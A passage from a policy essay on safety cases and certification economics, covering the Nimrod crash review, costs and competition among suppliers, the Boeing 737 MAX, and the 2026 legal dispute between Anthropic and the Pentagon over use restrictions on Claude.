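The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling, collected in a bay near the base of the wing, and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. The original design and later modifications had exposed the hot duct to fuel, so the danger had existed for decades.

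The Nimrod's safety case was finished the year before the accident. BAE Systems did most of the work for a project team in the ministry, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Entry 73 of the safety case listed the hazard of fuel and hot air in that part of the aircraft, but the analysis went wrong in two ways.

First, it rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning that one or two aircraft might have one in the fleet's whole life. Haddon-Cave found that the fleet averaged about 40 leaks a year between 1980 and 2005, about 1,000 in total. Few of these may have been in the dangerous bay, but anybody who had looked at the maintenance records would have had to justify the word "improbable". Second, the analysis assumed that the duct was hot only while the engines were starting, but crews kept it hot for long periods in flight to run a cooling system.

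According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The ministry's team failed to manage the work properly, and QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. He traced much of this to a shared assumption that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service had to be safe, which reduced the safety case to paperwork confirming that assumption. He warned that such documents had created a culture of "paper safety".

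The strongest criticism of safety cases is that a person whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop once there is enough to fill the document. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in 2011 and proposed that the analysis should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. The supplier of a target-recognition network is under the same pressure, because it has 10,000 good test results to present and isn't paid to look for errors such as misidentified ambulances.

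### Reforms, and the case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind people that they are looking for risks. He said they should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and that the people who know the system, rather than consultants, should write them. His review also led to the creation in 2010 of the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the ministry but independent of the teams that buy and fly the aircraft.

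Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's failed because people did the work badly. The same organisations, equally convinced that the aircraft was safe, could have filled in a checklist just as carelessly. The written argument also let Haddon-Cave find the exact word that was wrong, which might have been impossible if approval had rested only on a signature. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* also praises assurance cases because they let developers concentrate on what contributes to safety.

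The reply is right about checklists but understates the problem. Being able to find the error after 14 deaths is a poor substitute for finding it beforehand, which requires a competent reader who wants to find it. According to the same paper, people with a strong background in both safety and data science are extremely rare. JSP 936 recommends but does not require an independent check of the ethics work, and only for large projects, projects with significant ethical risk, and teams that regularly produce AI.

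The directive's compulsory monitoring could do more to prevent another accident like the Nimrod crash if someone checks the results against the safety case. If the case depends on fuel leaks being improbable, it should be reopened after a second leak. The drone's team could state in advance how many ambulances the drone can mark wrongly before its approval becomes invalid, and have someone outside the project count the errors.

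The ministry could also test its reviewers by secretly planting errors in a copy of the supplier's safety case. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 genuine errors. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones, the reviewers are finding around 60% of the errors. The document would then have had about 20 genuine errors, with about eight still undetected. If the reviewers find none of the planted errors, their approval is very weak evidence that the safety case is sound.

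## How evidence requirements affect competition among suppliers

Most of the checks that certifiers ask for, such as planting errors in a safety case to test its reviewers, take about as much work for a drone model that sells 20 units as for one that sells 2,000. They are therefore a heavier burden for suppliers with few sales. Evidence requirements can also affect competition in less obvious ways, some much better documented than others.

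### Fixed costs

Suppose a company spends $2 million to get a collision-warning box approved. Each box costs $15,000 to make, and a later software update requires another $200,000 in tests and reviews.

| Cost per box | 20 sold | 2,000 sold |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Approval and manufacture | $115,000 | $16,000 |
| Each approved update | $10,000 | $100 |

If buyers will pay $25,000 per box, each sale contributes $10,000 towards the cost of approval, so the company needs to sell 200 to break even. The cost of updates also affects safety, because the supplier with 20 boxes in service has a strong reason to put off an update, even one that fixes a fault.

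A newcomer that expects to sell 2,000 boxes can in principle borrow the $2 million. Fixed costs therefore do the most harm to companies that serve small markets or that investors don't yet trust.

By the Pentagon's estimates, some of these costs depend little on a supplier's size. Many of its suppliers need a cybersecurity certificate called CMMC Level 2. When the department proposed the scheme in 2023, it estimated the cost of the assessment and yearly confirmations at about $105,000 for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one, not counting the work of meeting the security requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would create grants to help small businesses and companies new to defence pay for the certificate.

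Avionics for light aircraft provide some direct evidence. Dynon, a small American company, had long sold cheap electronic flight displays to people who build their own aircraft, but owners of factory-built aircraft generally could not install them. In April 2016 the FAA approved a programme that let owners of certain Cessnas and Pipers fit a Dynon display without the full certification such equipment normally needs. Within months Garmin, a much larger avionics company, had approval for its own low-cost display. The lighter requirements let a newcomer into the market for factory-built aircraft, but also made approval cheaper for an established company. This is only one case, and electronics were getting cheaper anyway.

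Strong evidence shows that approval has large fixed costs. It is harder to say how many companies these costs keep out, because a company that never applies leaves no record.

### Who benefits from earlier approvals

A supplier with an approved product can often reuse part of that product's evidence for the next one, as EASA's guidance allows, while a rival with no approved product has to produce all of its evidence from scratch.

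An earlier approval can help rivals, because the authority has learned what to ask. The economist Ariel Stern measured this effect in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), using decades of US approvals of high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers. Pioneers, the first companies to get a new type of device approved, waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed them, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that such a delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing one of these devices to market.

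The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, but approval times fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines for a type of device. This suggests that much of the pioneers' extra wait came from uncertainty about what evidence would be enough. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they are less able to afford the delay. A start-up that spends $500,000 a month would need another $3.6 million to survive an extra 7.2 months.

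Stern's study is the best evidence here on any of these mechanisms, but it isn't an experiment. Companies choose which markets to enter, and the results may differ for devices that never won approval. Earlier studies of drugs found the opposite, an advantage for early movers, so the 34% may not apply to aircraft or weapons.

The FAA tends to settle new questions in issue papers, whose details normally stay between the applicant and the agency. A small company with a network like Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser may therefore have to work out many of the same answers again. Published guidance would spare it some of that work.

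### Seats on standards committees

A standards committee can decide which methods count as normal and which need a special argument. Large companies hold several of the leading positions in the group writing ED-324, the machine-learning standard for aviation. According to EUROCAE, the group's two chairs come from Airbus and Thales, its secretary from the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products, and its document editor from AVSI, a research cooperative.

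Serving on the committee that writes a standard also takes a larger share of a small company's working time. An engineer who spends one day a week on the committee takes up 2% of a ten-person company's working time, but almost none of Airbus's. Committee members may learn years in advance what evidence the standard will require.

The large companies clearly have the opportunity to bend the standard in their favour, but the evidence that they have done so is weak. They have the most experience of certification, and a standard written without them would probably be worse. The draft's limit at level C also constrains Airbus and Thales as much as anyone. Showing bias would require tracing particular clauses to the members who proposed them and finding that the clauses put rivals at a disadvantage without improving safety.

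### Control of technical data

A company that wants to replace another supplier's part needs to know what the part must do, how it connects to the rest of the system, and which tests it passed. If the owner of this technical data withholds it, the replacement can be much harder to certify.

In US defence contracts, the government's rights to data depend largely on who paid for the development. The government normally gets unlimited rights if it paid for all of it, but a company that paid for the development itself can usually stop the government from passing detailed design data to a rival. For a learned component, the useful material includes the training images, their labels and the test results. A rival without them may have to collect its own images before it can start work.

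The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, so the government would no longer have to show that a restriction is improper. It would also let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. These changes would probably help rival repair companies, but they could hurt a start-up whose main asset is its data. An open interface, like the one for the Air Force's exchangeable mission software, avoids some of this conflict because rivals can connect to the aircraft without seeing one another's code.

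A dispute over engine maintenance in civil aviation is good evidence that control of data affects competition. In 2016 the airlines' association, IATA, complained to the European Commission about competition in engine maintenance. Under a 2018 settlement, CFM International, which makes engines for the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320 family, agreed to license its repair manual to workshops even if they fitted other companies' regulator-approved parts. A workshop that couldn't use the manual would have struggled to install those parts despite their approval.

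### Too few assessors

A shortage of assessors can turn a modest requirement into a long delay. Suppose an assessment team needs a month for each application, on average, and applications arrive at random. In a standard model of queues, the average wait before the team starts is

ρ / (1 − ρ) months,

where ρ is the share of the time that the team is busy. At 80% the wait is four months, and at 95% it is 19. A large company can live on its other products while it waits, but a start-up may run out of money.

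The best available account of such shortages in defence is a study of Britain's assurance market by CETaS and CSEP, a research centre at Imperial College London. The researchers reviewed published material and held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. They studied companies that test and review AI rather than those that build it, but a shortage of testers and reviewers can delay the builders.

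The study's interviewees described a market that tends to return to familiar suppliers. Some defence and security work is open only to companies or staff with security clearances. Police forces, which the study also covers, often can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they turn to the same few vetted companies. In defence, QinetiQ runs testing at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a long-term agreement. A newcomer may therefore depend on an established company for access to a test range, though it would be worse off with no range at all.

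Small assurance companies also find it hard to accept contracts that might end after a pilot project or prevent them from keeping the rights to a tool they develop. They have no recognised certificate to prove that their work is good, so buyers can't easily tell a competent assessor from a poor one and often use their own staff instead.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as being at an early stage. Together, these sources are good evidence that assessors are scarce. The evidence that this scarcity favours established suppliers is only moderate, because 15 interviews can identify obstacles but can't show how many companies those obstacles have kept out.

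### Designing for the certifier: the Boeing 737 MAX

Suppliers also choose designs that need less evidence. EASA's limits give a company a reason to sell a landing system as a pilot aid before trying to sell it as an autopilot. Choices like this often make a product safer. They are hard to study because companies rarely publish the designs they rejected. The 737 MAX is an exception because investigators obtained Boeing's internal records after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

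In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an update of its most popular airliner with much more efficient engines. The following July American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

Boeing saved time by reusing the 737's existing approval for the MAX. Many unchanged parts did not have to meet the newest rules, and airlines could expect their 737 pilots to switch to the MAX after a short computer-based course. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee. The discount would have totaled $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft.

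The larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The House committee found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training work. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

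Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could activate it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the change. The group left MCAS out of its report and did not require simulator training. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

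The FAA depended on Boeing for much of the checking. The agency doesn't have enough specialists to examine everything itself, so it lets approved manufacturers appoint employees to judge compliance on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

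Delegating certification work to a manufacturer's employees matters most when test results count against the product. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found that four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result but did not report it to the FAA.

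Competition explains only part of this, since Airbus was under pressure too. But the rivalry made Boeing hurry, its contract with Southwest required it to pay if pilots needed simulator training, and the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for the work it had delegated. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and limits what the FAA can delegate before it has reviewed the most important assumptions.

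MCAS was ordinary software that engineers could have read line by line. An authority with few experts on neural networks would rely even more on the supplier, so it should be especially careful about whom it lets judge the evidence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Boeing played down a new function that might have required more pilot training. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic, by contrast, told the Pentagon that its model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon would not let a supplier make that decision.

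US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

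Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits on weapons use came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that the law and military commanders should decide how to use a weapon, and that a company should have no veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. He also feared the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argues from outside government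 that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

After the talks failed, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

According to the California court's order, Anthropic had little control over a model once it was in use. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it based its case on a loss of trust in the company.

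These facts answer the fear that Anthropic might switch off a model in the middle of a battle. They only partly answer the fear that it might train the next version to refuse certain tasks, since testing can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Every supplier poses that problem, though, and the Pentagon could keep the old version until it was satisfied with the new one.

Anthropic had already passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work, and Claude had high-level security authorisations for government cloud systems. Those approvals concerned the security of the company and its product, so they did not show whether Claude could choose targets reliably.

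The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked the wider bans, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised functions (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular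 overreach" at the hearing in May.

The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed several panels that sided with the government.

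Anthropic cited the unpredictability of language models as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges treated it as a reason the Pentagon might distrust the product. Neither argument establishes whether Claude would be safe enough in a particular weapon. Directive 3000.09 leaves that judgement to Pentagon officials, who are supposed to base it on realistic tests. The any-lawful-use clause doesn't replace those tests, because a lawful use is not necessarily a reliable one.

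The dispute could discourage other suppliers from telling customers about their products' limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. If a supplier can lose far more than one contract after giving such a warning, others may keep their doubts to themselves. But if suppliers can forbid lawful uses and a military has few alternatives, a company could end up making a decision that belongs to military officials. Requiring suppliers to disclose known weaknesses, and requiring the officials who approve a weapon to record how they dealt with them, could reduce both dangers. That wouldn't resolve Anthropic's objection of principle, and the company would still have to be free not to sell.

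### Protection for incumbents, or a chance for newcomers?

Critics of strict certification say that it protects established companies, which already have money, approved products and contacts. Defenders reply that without a trusted test, buyers choose the name they know, and a careful newcomer has no way to show that its product is better.

The defenders' argument depends on how well the test separates good products from bad ones. Suppose half of all newcomers' products are good, and a buyer wants to be 90% sure before choosing one. Without a test, the buyer never chooses a newcomer. Now add a strict test that 95% of good products pass and only 10% of bad ones. The probability that a product that passed is good is

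0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%,

so the newcomer can compete. If a lenient test lets through half of the bad products, the figure is only about 66%, and the buyer goes back to the familiar name. Making a test easier to pass can therefore hurt the very companies it was supposed to help.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the test. If only the established company can afford a strict test, the requirement protects that company from competitors, even if the test is accurate. A long list of documents that nobody reads carefully is expensive to produce and gives the buyer little information.

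The evidence supports the critics more on cost than on rigour. Fixed fees, unclear guidance and long queues burden small companies without improving safety. Stern's results suggest that authorities can shorten approval times by stating clearly what they want. Shared tests, such as Britain's AI Model Arena, and AI tools that draft documents can also cut costs for small suppliers.

Publishing more of what authorities have already accepted would help followers most, but pioneers, who already wait longer, would have less reason to go first if rivals could copy the arguments they worked out with the regulator. An authority that wants newcomers to attempt the first approval of a new kind of system could pay part of the cost in exchange for the right to publish the reasoning. It would have to keep funding separate from approval decisions so that nobody feels obliged to approve a project the authority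 has helped fund.
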